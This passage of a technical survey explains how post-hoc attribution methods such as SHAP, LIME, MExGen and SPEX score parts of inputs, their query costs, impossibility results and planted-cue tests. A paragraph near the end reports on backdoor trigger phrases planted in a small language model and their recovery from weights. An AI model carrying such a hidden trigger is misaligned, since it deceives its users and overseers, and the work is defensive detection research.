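An exact Shapley calculation requires querying the model on all 2ⁿ subsets of n units. At one query per second, a 20-sentence file, with 1,048,576 subsets, would take 12 days, and a 30-sentence file would take 34 years.

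One way to estimate the scores from a sample is to add the sentences in a random order and record how much each one changes the output. With 20 sentences, each order takes 19 new queries, since all orders share the empty file and the complete one. A sentence's score is its average change over m orders, and the standard error of that average is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the changes. In the "not bad" example, adding "bad" changed the score by −0.4 or 0.4, so s was 0.4. For a sentence that varies as much, the cost is as follows:

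| Random orders | Queries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 480 | 0.08 |
| 100 | about 1,900 | 0.04 |
| 400 | about 7,600 | 0.02 |
| 1,600 | about 30,400 | 0.01 |

Halving the error takes four times as many queries. After 1,900 queries, the lender still couldn't tell a true score of 0.03 from zero.

More queries do not help if the form of the explanation is too simple. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted surrogates to growing samples of masked texts, from about 4,100 to 16,400 queries for a 256-word review. The linear surrogate's fidelity levelled off, while the fidelity of a surrogate with interactions kept rising. A lender who sees no improvement after doubling the number of queries may have reached the limit of what single scores can express.

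MExGen saves queries by scoring individual words only in the sentences that seem most important. For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, scoring all 600 words at five queries per word would take 3,000 queries. MExGen can instead remove each sentence once, which takes 30 queries, and split only the three most important sentences into words. That leaves 60 words and 27 whole sentences to score, which takes 435 queries at five per unit, for a total of 465. Its variant of LIME uses five to ten queries per unit and removes at most two or three units at a time so that the copies stay close to the original.

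The researchers tested the rankings by deleting the highest-ranked parts of the input and measuring the change in the output. MExGen did better than the SHAP library's method for long texts on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. It also did better than most rankings that the language models produced when asked which parts had mattered. Leave-one-out, the version of MExGen that needs the least computation, removes each unit once and did nearly as well as the others. For Llama-3-8B on one set of news articles, it scored 22.1, against 22.4 for the LIME variant.

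But the coarse first pass can miss sentences that matter. If two sentences in the loan file both report the fall in income, removing either one changes little while the other remains, so both get low scores and MExGen may split neither. Removing both together would reveal their combined effect, but for the larger models the researchers used only leave-one-out at the sentence level. MExGen also lets users exclude parts of the prompt from scoring. If the lender excludes its standing instructions, the explanation cannot show that an instruction to be cautious caused the refusal.

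### Answers that vary between runs

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can get different answers. Shapley's guarantees assume that every subset of the input has one fixed value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which guarantees still hold when that value varies.

Completeness is the easiest property to lose. In the "not bad" example, the text with only "not" scored 0.4, and the calculation uses this value once for each word. Suppose we query the model separately for each word and get 0.4 when scoring "not" but 0.5 when scoring "bad". The scores are then 0.3 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", which add up to 0.25, although the difference from the baseline is 0.3.

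Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores completeness and, for ten features, cuts the number of queries from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model seem more consistent than it is in use. The scores add up correctly for one set of random answers, but another run could produce different answers.

A feature that never changes the measured output scores zero, even if the answers are not stored. But the model draws separate answers for the file with and without a given sentence, and these will often differ by chance even if the sentence has no real influence. An irrelevant sentence can therefore easily get a nonzero score, and storing the answers does not prevent this. Averaging several answers for each subset reduces the noise but requires proportionally more model calls. A lender who can read token probabilities avoids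 most of the problem, because the model computes them before it picks a token at random.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini for a diagnosis based on four to ten symptoms. They compared the full Shapley calculation without storage with methods that need less computation. The version with storage stayed consistently close to the full calculation, while leave-one-out's agreement with it fluctuated. Recalculating Shapley values within a sliding window of three neighbouring symptoms gave stability between the two. These results show how well the shortcuts reproduce the full calculation, whose own scores vary from run to run.

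### Finding joint effects in long texts

Single-word scores credit "never" and "fails" separately with making "Her acting never fails to impress" positive, and none of these shortcuts corrects that. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for combinations such as "never fails". Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since 100 words contain 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods for scoring interactions stopped at about 20 features, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

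SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one term for every group of features. For "This is not bad", the sum is

score = 0.45 + 0.15·n + 0·b + 0.20·n·b

where n is 1 if "not" is present and −1 if it is absent, and b does the same for "bad". This reproduces all four scores in the example, and the last term represents the interaction. A long text has an astronomical number of possible terms, but few of them are large. For film reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX kept about 100 terms on average.

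To find those terms, SPEX uses a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. It masks words in planned patterns and uses each pattern to calculate sums of many terms. Because large terms are rare, many of these sums contain only one large term. SPEX then shifts the pattern, which either flips that term's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in the term's group. After enough shifts, the sequence of signs identifies the group. SPEX subtracts the terms it has found and repeats the search on what is left.

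The number of queries grows slowly with length, from 31,488 for about 100 units to 43,008 for 1,000 or more. Kang and colleagues then masked words or sentences at random and measured how well each explanation predicted the output. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average output.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
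| Reviews of 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Reviews of 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The researchers call this faithfulness, but it measures fidelity only on randomly masked text. With random masking, nearly every test copy of a 256-word review keeps between 104 and 152 words. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, and SHAP's scores are meant to add up to a total, so neither is designed to predict the output for half-masked reviews. SHAP's result of −17.31 shows that adding up its scores is a poor way to predict what the model will do when half the words are missing, but it does not show that SHAP misdescribes the original review.

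SPEX also produced more specific hypotheses about errors. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, then asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences had a joint effect with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem. The analysis used the probabilities of "True" and "False", which OpenAI provided for that model.

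The researchers did not report a test of that hypothesis, but they ran a relevant check on a small Llama model, which was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a closing remark about not having stretched. When the researchers deleted the remark, accuracy rose to 20.8%, so the remark did mislead the model, but it accounted for only a small part of the errors.

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for most uses. Butler and colleagues cut the number to about a tenth with ProxySPEX, which they tested on texts of up to 512 words. The running time fell by less, a factor of about three to five. They had noticed that when a group of features has a large joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. ProxySPEX masks words at random, queries the model and fits a set of small decision trees to the outputs, since such trees are good at building up large groups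 from smaller ones. It then extracts the joint effects from the trees, and about 200 terms are enough to keep nearly all of the fidelity.

This shortcut fails if a combination matters but its parts do not, and the trees performed worse in a simulation with such combinations. SPEX can also fail if a model's output depends on very many groups at once. Both teams concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores. A refused applicant could not do much with 200 interactions, though an engineer might find the strongest few useful.

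### What becomes finer

The methods refine different parts of granularity:

| Method | Unit scored | Content of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Finer where the first pass finds something important | Still one score per unit |
| llmSHAP | Chosen by the user | Still one score per unit |
| LIME-LLM | Still words | Still one score per word, now relative to fluent replacements |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | Chosen by the user | Adds scores for groups of units |

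Each explanation from these methods covers only one prompt and one answer. If the lender's model refuses a second applicant, the lender has to pay for a new set of queries to explain that refusal.

When these methods work from queries alone, they also attribute a model's outputs only to parts of the input. But Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX inside a Llama model, using 96 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, as the features. They switched off random subsets of the heads and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. The results helped them choose which heads to remove, with less loss of accuracy than when they used a linear surrogate. The calculation was the same as for words, but switching off heads requires white-box access.

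## What can be proved about such explanations

A refused applicant who sees a score for income will probably want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even exact SHAP scores cannot answer this question in general. Other researchers have since proved related results about anchors and counterfactual explanations. All of these proofs rely on assumptions, some of which fail for explanations that score the words of a text.

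### A score as evidence about the model

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the user must choose between two hypotheses about the model after seeing the scores. In the loan case, the hypotheses are that a slightly higher income raises the estimate and that it does not. Another user might ask whether an X-ray model is sensitive to a watermark it should ignore. Users may choose by any rule, even a coin toss, as long as they look only at the scores.

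Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its specificity is the probability that the user says "a higher income helps" when it does, and its sensitivity is the probability that the user says "it does not help" when it does not. Both are measured on the model where the rule does worst. A user who always says "it helps" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. The two numbers always add up to 1 for guessing, so a rule that beats guessing needs a higher total.

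The theorem applies to feature attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a white-box method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

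There are two further assumptions. The feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the input, and some of the baseline's values must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and to follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are. Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

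specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The total therefore never exceeds 1, and no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

### Different models with the same score

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. Completeness then makes the score equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The table gives three functions the model might compute. Each is linear between the values shown and continues with the same slope just past 1.

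| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Peaked | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Dipped | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | Output rises |

A user who sees a score of 1 cannot tell the steady function from the peaked one. If the user says "raising it helps" with probability p, they are right with probability p for the steady function and 1 − p for the peaked one, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Functions that match over part of their range can also have different scores. The dipped function is identical to the steady one from 0.5 upwards, but its score is −2 rather than 1.

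The general proof constructs such a function for any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. The function has the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continues as a straight line outside it. Changing the line's slope changes the average output over the baseline but nothing near the input, so some slope produces the chosen score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding functions of the other features does not affect this one's score.

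The theorem shows that two models can share a summary even when they differ on exactly the question the user asked.

### How often the scores mislead

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the score has the wrong sign on average. They took functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, drew a at random from a bell curve centred on 0, and checked whether the score at x = 1 had the same sign as the slope there. For suitable baselines, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. For example, suppose n is 2 and the baseline values are −0.8 and 0.8, equally often. If a is 1, the function is rising at x = 1 but the score is −0.64. Over all values of a, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time.

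This result depends heavily on the baseline. The proof uses a baseline that averages zero, a condition missing from the stated proposition. With a single baseline value of 0.9, close to the input, the sign would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

The researchers then used real data from five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three image collections. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 inputs per network. For each feature they tested, they asked whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.

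SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, LIME and the model's slope at the input sometimes did much better, but often failed too. On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

The question about raising a feature put SHAP at a disadvantage because the researchers took a higher score as a sign that raising the feature would help. That reading fails even for linear models. Suppose a model's estimate rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $38,000 where the average is $50,000. SHAP gives income a score of −0.12 because the applicant earns less than average, yet a higher income would help. A user who knows the average can recover the correct slope of 0.01 by dividing −0.12 by −12, the difference from the average in thousands of dollars. The same problem may explain why Integrated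 Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no applicant can be below the minimum.

The sensitivity question is a fairer test because it uses only the size of the score, and SHAP did poorly on it too. The image results are harder to apply to ordinary use because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people usually look at explanations of whole patches. LIME also worked differently in these experiments than it does on text. It changed each number slightly and fitted a line to the outputs, so it estimated the local slope, which suits questions about small changes. Its success on tables is therefore no evidence that the text version, which deletes words, works equally well.

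### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model of a flexible type. A lender that knows more about its own model may still have a guarantee. If it built the model so that the estimate never falls as income rises, raising income cannot hurt, whatever the score. Knowing only that the output cannot change faster than a certain rate is not enough, because the proof still works for functions with that limit.

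LIME falls outside the theorem because its weights need not add up to the difference from the baseline, but that does not make it reliable. For SHAP, the proof covers only the version that fills in absent features from unrelated records. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that keeps correlated features together but have not proved it.

For language models, the most important restriction is on the features. The peaked function requires values between the baseline and the input, and a word that is either kept or removed has none. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, which excludes words treated this way. If each word's effect doesn't depend on the other words, its SHAP score is exactly the effect of removing it.

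Interactions cause a similar problem. In "This is not bad", the score of 0 for "bad" is the average of two opposite effects, and the average alone does not determine either effect. Any score can occur with any effect of deleting "bad" from the complete sentence, as long as the required outputs stay within the range the model allows. With continuous features, the scores can mislead even without interactions.

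Bilodeau and colleagues cite, as an example, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem does not apply directly to this study, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The study's conclusion could still be wrong if a criterion's effects in combination with different sets of other criteria cancelled out.

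*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to the model and stable when the model is retrained. The proof checker Lean has verified the core argument, which relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. If income and loan amount carry nearly the same information, a lender's old model may rely mainly on income and its replacement on loan amount, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. Since a ranking that changes may be right about both models, instability is a problem for someone who wants to know which features matter in general, but not necessarily for an applicant whom one particular model refused.

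### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. To find out whether an estimate is sensitive to income, a lender can try random incomes near the applicant's and see whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate L, a change of size ε must extend over a range of incomes, so random queries will soon find it. The probability of finding it with n queries is

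1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change in income that the lender tries. If the model ignores income, no query will show a change, so there are no false alarms. This assumes that the same input always gets the same output, which often fails for language models.

The number of queries needed depends on how many features the lender wants to change together. With L = 1, five queries are enough to detect a change of 0.01 in the output with over 90% probability when one feature varies by up to 0.05. For ten features that may vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. Each additional feature multiplies that number by 2.5, so all 21 features of a loan application would take about half a billion queries. Checking the 21 features separately would take 105 queries, fewer than the 440 that AlMarri and colleagues used to explain each loan, but it would miss effects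 that appear only when several features change together.

The lender also rarely knows L. If the model's output can change more abruptly than assumed, a few queries may miss the change. With a single query, and without any scores, the lender can still find out whether an income of $44,000 would have been enough.

### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Perhaps an explanation that cannot answer the user's question still narrows down how the model behaves. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, propose a minimal condition for this:

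1. Start with all the models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep the ones that give the output the user saw for this input.
3. Of these, keep the ones for which the explanation is also correct.
4. Draw some other inputs at random and compare the outputs that the models left after steps 2 and 3 could give for them.

The explanation is informative if step 3 has some chance of ruling out a combination of outputs that was still possible after step 2. A user's background knowledge therefore matters as much as the explanation. If the user knows that the model is linear, its output and slope at one point determine it everywhere. But if the model might also have tiny ripples, the slope could belong to a ripple, so it rules out no combination of outputs at a random set of other inputs.

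Günther and colleagues obtained the same pattern for four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with a precision below 1 | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
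| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A decision tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the counterfactual is the closest one |

SHAP fails for deep trees because an applicant's scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. When the features are continuous, randomly chosen applicants almost never share an exact value. A deep enough tree can give each of them any output in a separate tiny region and still produce the same SHAP scores. Limiting the depth limits the number of these regions.

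A counterfactual explanation might be that a model refused an applicant with an income of $38,000 but would approve the same application at $44,000. If we assume nothing about the model, it might still refuse at $44,001 or at $43,999, so we know its decision only for the exact application in the counterfactual. If that counterfactual is the closest possible one, we also know that every smaller change would fail. But the programs used in practice search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Even with that guarantee, the applicant would learn only that smaller changes fail, not which other changes would lead to approval.

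Günther and colleagues proved that if one explanation of a given kind is uninformative in these cases, any finite number of them is too, except when the explanations are anchors that overlap. A lender could collect SHAP scores for a thousand applicants and still not be able to rule out any possible set of outputs for the next hundred.

"Rule out" has a very strict meaning here, though. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 counts as uninformative because every new input drawn from its region could be an exception. For ten inputs, the chance of that is about one in ten trillion, so most people would find such an anchor very informative. The counterfactual at $44,000 also counts as uninformative, because a random sample would almost never include exactly that application. But it is valuable to an applicant who can submit it. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future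 work and say that explanations can still be a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code. Their results cover tables of numbers, and they leave text and language models as an open question.

The result does show that we cannot tell from an explanation of a complex model alone how far beyond the explained input it applies. We also need information about how the model behaves on nearby inputs.

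### Adding the missing information

Several of the same researchers work out what that information might look like in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026). In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the suggestion will still hold when she is two years older and that having more than $14,000 would not count against her, but the counterfactual doesn't guarantee either.

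An explanation card adds to a suggestion the range within which it holds. In an example based on German loan records, the suggestion for an applicant without savings is to build up 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount also works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference within that range, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might. The card also describes similar applicants who would get the same refusal and the same advice.

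This information covers a whole region of inputs, which makes the counterfactual informative in the sense defined above. Günther and colleagues proved that knowing that further increases in one feature are safe is not enough, because this describes only a line through the space of possible applications. A region can be too small to be useful, but the card at least shows its size.

For SHAP, they consider a 43-year-old patient whose age has a score of −0.22 in a model that predicts heart disease. A doctor might plot the age scores of similar patients, see that they rise with age, and conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one of their examples, the age scores rise with age but the patient's predicted risk falls. Changing the patient's age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot doesn't show those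 changes.

The SHAP card checks for this by querying the model. It takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, varies each one's age and records how the prediction changes. It then draws the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines around the plot. The plot is a fair guide to what the model does when age changes if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. This check is much like the direct querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For a single patient, the doctor could look at the recorded predictions and skip the SHAP scores.

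So far the evidence for the cards is proofs and worked examples. Günther and colleagues built them for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, using data on loans, incomes and heart disease. They suggest user studies as future work, so nobody yet knows whether applicants or doctors who receive a card draw better conclusions. The loan card also requires white-box access, because the program reads the safe range from the branches of a decision tree. An outsider could test applications near the counterfactual but could not be sure about the ones in between.

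### The criticism from logic

Researchers in automated reasoning, which uses logic to prove facts about programs, have a different objection. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) sets two basic requirements for SHAP: irrelevant features should score zero, and relevant ones should not. SHAP can fail both at once, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show with a model of two features, here called A and B. They explain the output for the last row:

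| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so A is relevant and B is not. SHAP's scores suggest the opposite. The average output is 0.75 over all four rows, 1 over the rows where A is 1, and 1.25 over the rows where B is 1. Adding A therefore changes the expected output by 0.25 if A is added before B and by −0.25 if it is added after, so its score, the average of the two, is 0. Adding B changes the expected output by 0.5 if B is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its score is 0.25. Someone who relied on these scores to change the output would change B, which has no effect.

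Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives a similar example with three features, where the only relevant feature scores 0 and the two irrelevant ones score −0.0625 and −0.25. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that nobody should trust Shapley values as explanations if they can rank features inadequately.

One reply is that SHAP measures something different. It compares the input with all four rows, so it counts B's effect on the model when A is 0. A scores 0.5 and B scores 1 against the row where both features are 0, while A scores −0.5 and B scores 0 against the row where only B is 1. Both score 0 against the other two rows, so the averages are 0 for A and 0.25 for B, as before. A's zero comes from two real effects that cancel, just as the zero for "bad" does in "not bad". Users may still read the scores as a guide to what would change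 this output, so the example is a good reason not to treat a zero as proof that a feature doesn't matter.

The logical definition has its own weakness, because it considers every combination of values, however unrealistic. If A were always 1 in practice, a single input that cannot occur could still make A count as relevant. Marques-Silva acknowledges this criticism and points to methods that first work out which inputs can occur.

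The critics have also become less opposed to Shapley values themselves. Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function that SHAP uses and propose replacing it with one based on logical explanations. For instance, a set of features could be worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, A would score 1 and B would score 0. These scores meet both requirements, but they no longer show how much the features raise or lower the output.

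Marques-Silva extends the charge to LIME and anchors, and writes that model-agnostic methods "will produce unsound results". For anchors, the charge partly reflects a stricter standard, because a logical explanation is like an anchor with no exceptions, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for a precision of 0.95. Queries alone usually cannot prove that an anchor has no exceptions, because there are too many inputs to try. If 300 random copies all get the same decision, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 1% of such copies. That may be enough for a refused applicant who wants to know whether to reapply, but not for an engineer who must rule out a dangerous failure.

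To get certainty, a program usually has to reason about the model's internals. This is practical for decision trees and some larger collections of trees, but Marques-Silva concedes that medium-sized and large neural networks have been a challenge since 2019. Newer methods handle more complex networks by considering only inputs within a fixed distance of the original, so their guarantees hold only within that distance.

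## Tests in which the right answer is known

Suppose a lender worries that SHAP or LIME would fail to reveal a credit model's reliance on something irrelevant, such as the code of the branch that took the application. To find out, the lender can train a model on files in which the branch code decides the outcome, confirm that the model has learned to rely on the code, and check whether the explanations point to it. In tests like this, the experimenters decide in advance what a model will rely on, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues worked out the right answers by querying finished models. Sarpong and Commey note that human annotators cannot supply this kind of answer, because their markings show only which explanations are plausible.

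### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, start from a film review that contains the word "eastwood". One white-box method gives that word the highest score in the review, and LIME gives it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to favour certain names cannot tell which to believe. The researchers therefore planted cues in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity:

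1. They invented words that appear nowhere in the original texts, and chose a rule by which those words decide the label.
2. They copied some of the texts, inserted the words at random places and relabelled the copies by the rule. This made each collection 20% larger.
3. They trained one classifier on the enlarged collection and another on the original.
4. They tested both on new texts that all contained the cue. The first kind of classifier was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second 50%, so only the cue could explain the difference.
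5. They ranked the words of each text with each explanation method and counted how many of the planted words came out on top.

Under the simplest rule, one invented word decides the label. Under the second, that word counts only if another invented word is also present. Under the third, two invented words are present and the one that comes first decides the label. The table gives the share of planted words that ranked in the top one or two places, averaged over the three collections. "Slope size" is a white-box method that scores a word by how steeply the output changes with the numbers that represent the word. An LSTM is an older type of network than BERT.

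| Classifier and method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, LIME | 99% | 75% | 75% |
| BERT, slope size | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| LSTM, LIME | 100% | 78% | 77% |
| LSTM, slope size | 77% | 51% | 53% |

LIME was the only model-agnostic method in the test. It almost always found a single planted word, even in reviews of about 200 words, where a random guess would be right one time in 200. With two-word cues it often missed one of the words. Slope size was better on BERT and much worse on the LSTM, so a good result on one type of network does not carry over to another.

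Even a perfect hit rate would leave part of the third rule unexplained. A chart with both invented words at the top counts as entirely correct, but it doesn't show that their order decides the label.

These LIME results use 3,000 changed copies of each text. With 100 copies, LIME found the single word in BERT's toxicity comments 67% of the time, down from 100%. Integrated Gradients found the single word in long reviews 99% of the time with one baseline and 28% with another. A developer with a real model would not know in advance which settings to trust.

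### Making sure that the model uses the cue

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photos that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them. They then scored how similar each method's heat map was to an ideal one that marked only the background, with 1 meaning identical. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58, while the best method, Integrated Gradients, scored 0.70. The researchers concluded that most methods could identify the background cue.

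But the ideal map may have been wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on this dataset could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. So an explanation that also marked the animal might have been correct.

Zhou and colleagues closed this loophole by making the original content useless. They took photos of two similar bird species and relabelled them by coin toss. Then they altered every photo in one of the new classes, for example with a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. A network that doesn't use the alteration will be right only 50% of the time on average. They trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that were right on more than 95% of the test photos. With 200 test photos, random guessing would reach that accuracy less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

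For these networks, nearly all of an explanation's score should fall inside the altered area. Of the five methods, which included LIME, SHAP came closest, with an average of 69%. The altered area covered an average of 40% of the photo, so random scores would have reached 40%. Some of the 31% that fell outside may be noise, since the measure adds up the sizes of all the scores and many tiny errors can make a large total. SHAP did better on more visible watermarks, but developers most need help with the ones that are hard to see.

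A network can also assign a photo to the unaltered class because the photo has no watermark. The methods often missed this, LIME because it hides patches of the image, which can remove a watermark but cannot add one. Likewise, if a credit model refused every file without a branch code, deleting sentences from a refused file would never reveal the cause, but a counterfactual search that could add text might.

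White-box methods can have the same problem. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned that a small patch in the image means "sheep" and so mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heat map of such a photo could not show the missing patch. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether SHAP, applied to features inside a language model, picks out the ones affected by a known edit to the text. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something, where 0.5 is chance.

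### Cues that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects a watermark hardly needs an explanation because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, they can compare the model's outputs with and without it. Explanations would be more valuable if they revealed cues nobody had thought of, but the hit rates above don't measure this well, because the experimenters knew which inputs to explain. Suppose a branch code appears in one loan file in 1,000. A lender who explains 100 randomly chosen files has about a 10% chance of including one with the code, and would still have to recognise the code as a fault.

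In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods using X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. None of the methods was model-agnostic. Four used the network's gradients, one (TCAV) measured the influence of concepts that the user names, and one ranked the training images by their influence on the network's prediction.

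To imitate a user who does not know about the tag, the researchers took X-rays without it and compared the explanations from a network that relied on the tag with those from one that did not. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the two networks' heat maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the slope-based methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The researchers concluded that the heat maps would not alert the user. But their own rule of thumb counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks did produce different maps under three of the methods. A user would still struggle to notice this, because they have only one network and don't know what a sound one's heat maps would look like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may detect unknown cues, but its score is based on comparing two models, and the user does not have the second.

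Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier with a planted fault, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned participants about possible false cues, the median fell to 2 for those who saw TCAV results and stayed at 3 for the others.

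*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment that tested model-agnostic methods on tabular data made faulty by missing values. Participants were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP explanations, 48.0% with LIME, and 40.7% with the model's predictions alone. The difference between LIME and the predictions alone was not statistically significant.

Other methods search for unknown cues more directly. *UNMASK* (2026) prompts a language model with batches of training texts, without their labels, to suggest surface patterns that should not matter for the task. Each suggestion includes a rule that a program can check on any text, and later steps test whether the classifier responds to edits. The method can therefore find an unknown cue by testing suspected ones, but only if the language model suggests it.

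*Hide and Seek* (2026) instead tests for a decline in reliance on legitimate features. Its model-agnostic method hides recognisable things in an image. The researchers trained 11 classifiers per dataset, varying the share of training images with a coloured block that revealed the class from 0% to 100%. As the classifiers came to rely on the block, the scores of the real contents fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A developer could therefore take unusually low scores as a sign that something else is driving the output, though the scores would not identify it. A developer with a single classifier would also need to know how high the scores should be.

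Methods that only remove parts of ordinary inputs cannot find some cues. For example, a language model may behave normally until its prompt contains a secret trigger phrase, and deleting words from prompts without the phrase will not reveal it. With white-box access, it may be possible to recover the phrase from the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports an experiment with six planted phrases, such as "Marble cascade", in a small language model. Two versions of a test on the weights recovered part of the phrase in all six cases, and a third version did so in four.

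### Alarms when nothing is wrong

A method that always highlights watermarks will find every planted watermark, so a hit rate is of little use without a false alarm rate. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) found that some methods are more prone to false alarms than others. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) used tagged images to test explanations of networks that relied on the tag and of networks that did not. The table shows how similar each heat map of a dog photo is to an ideal map that marks only the tag.

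| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On these photos, a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the network used the tag. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, at 0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients.

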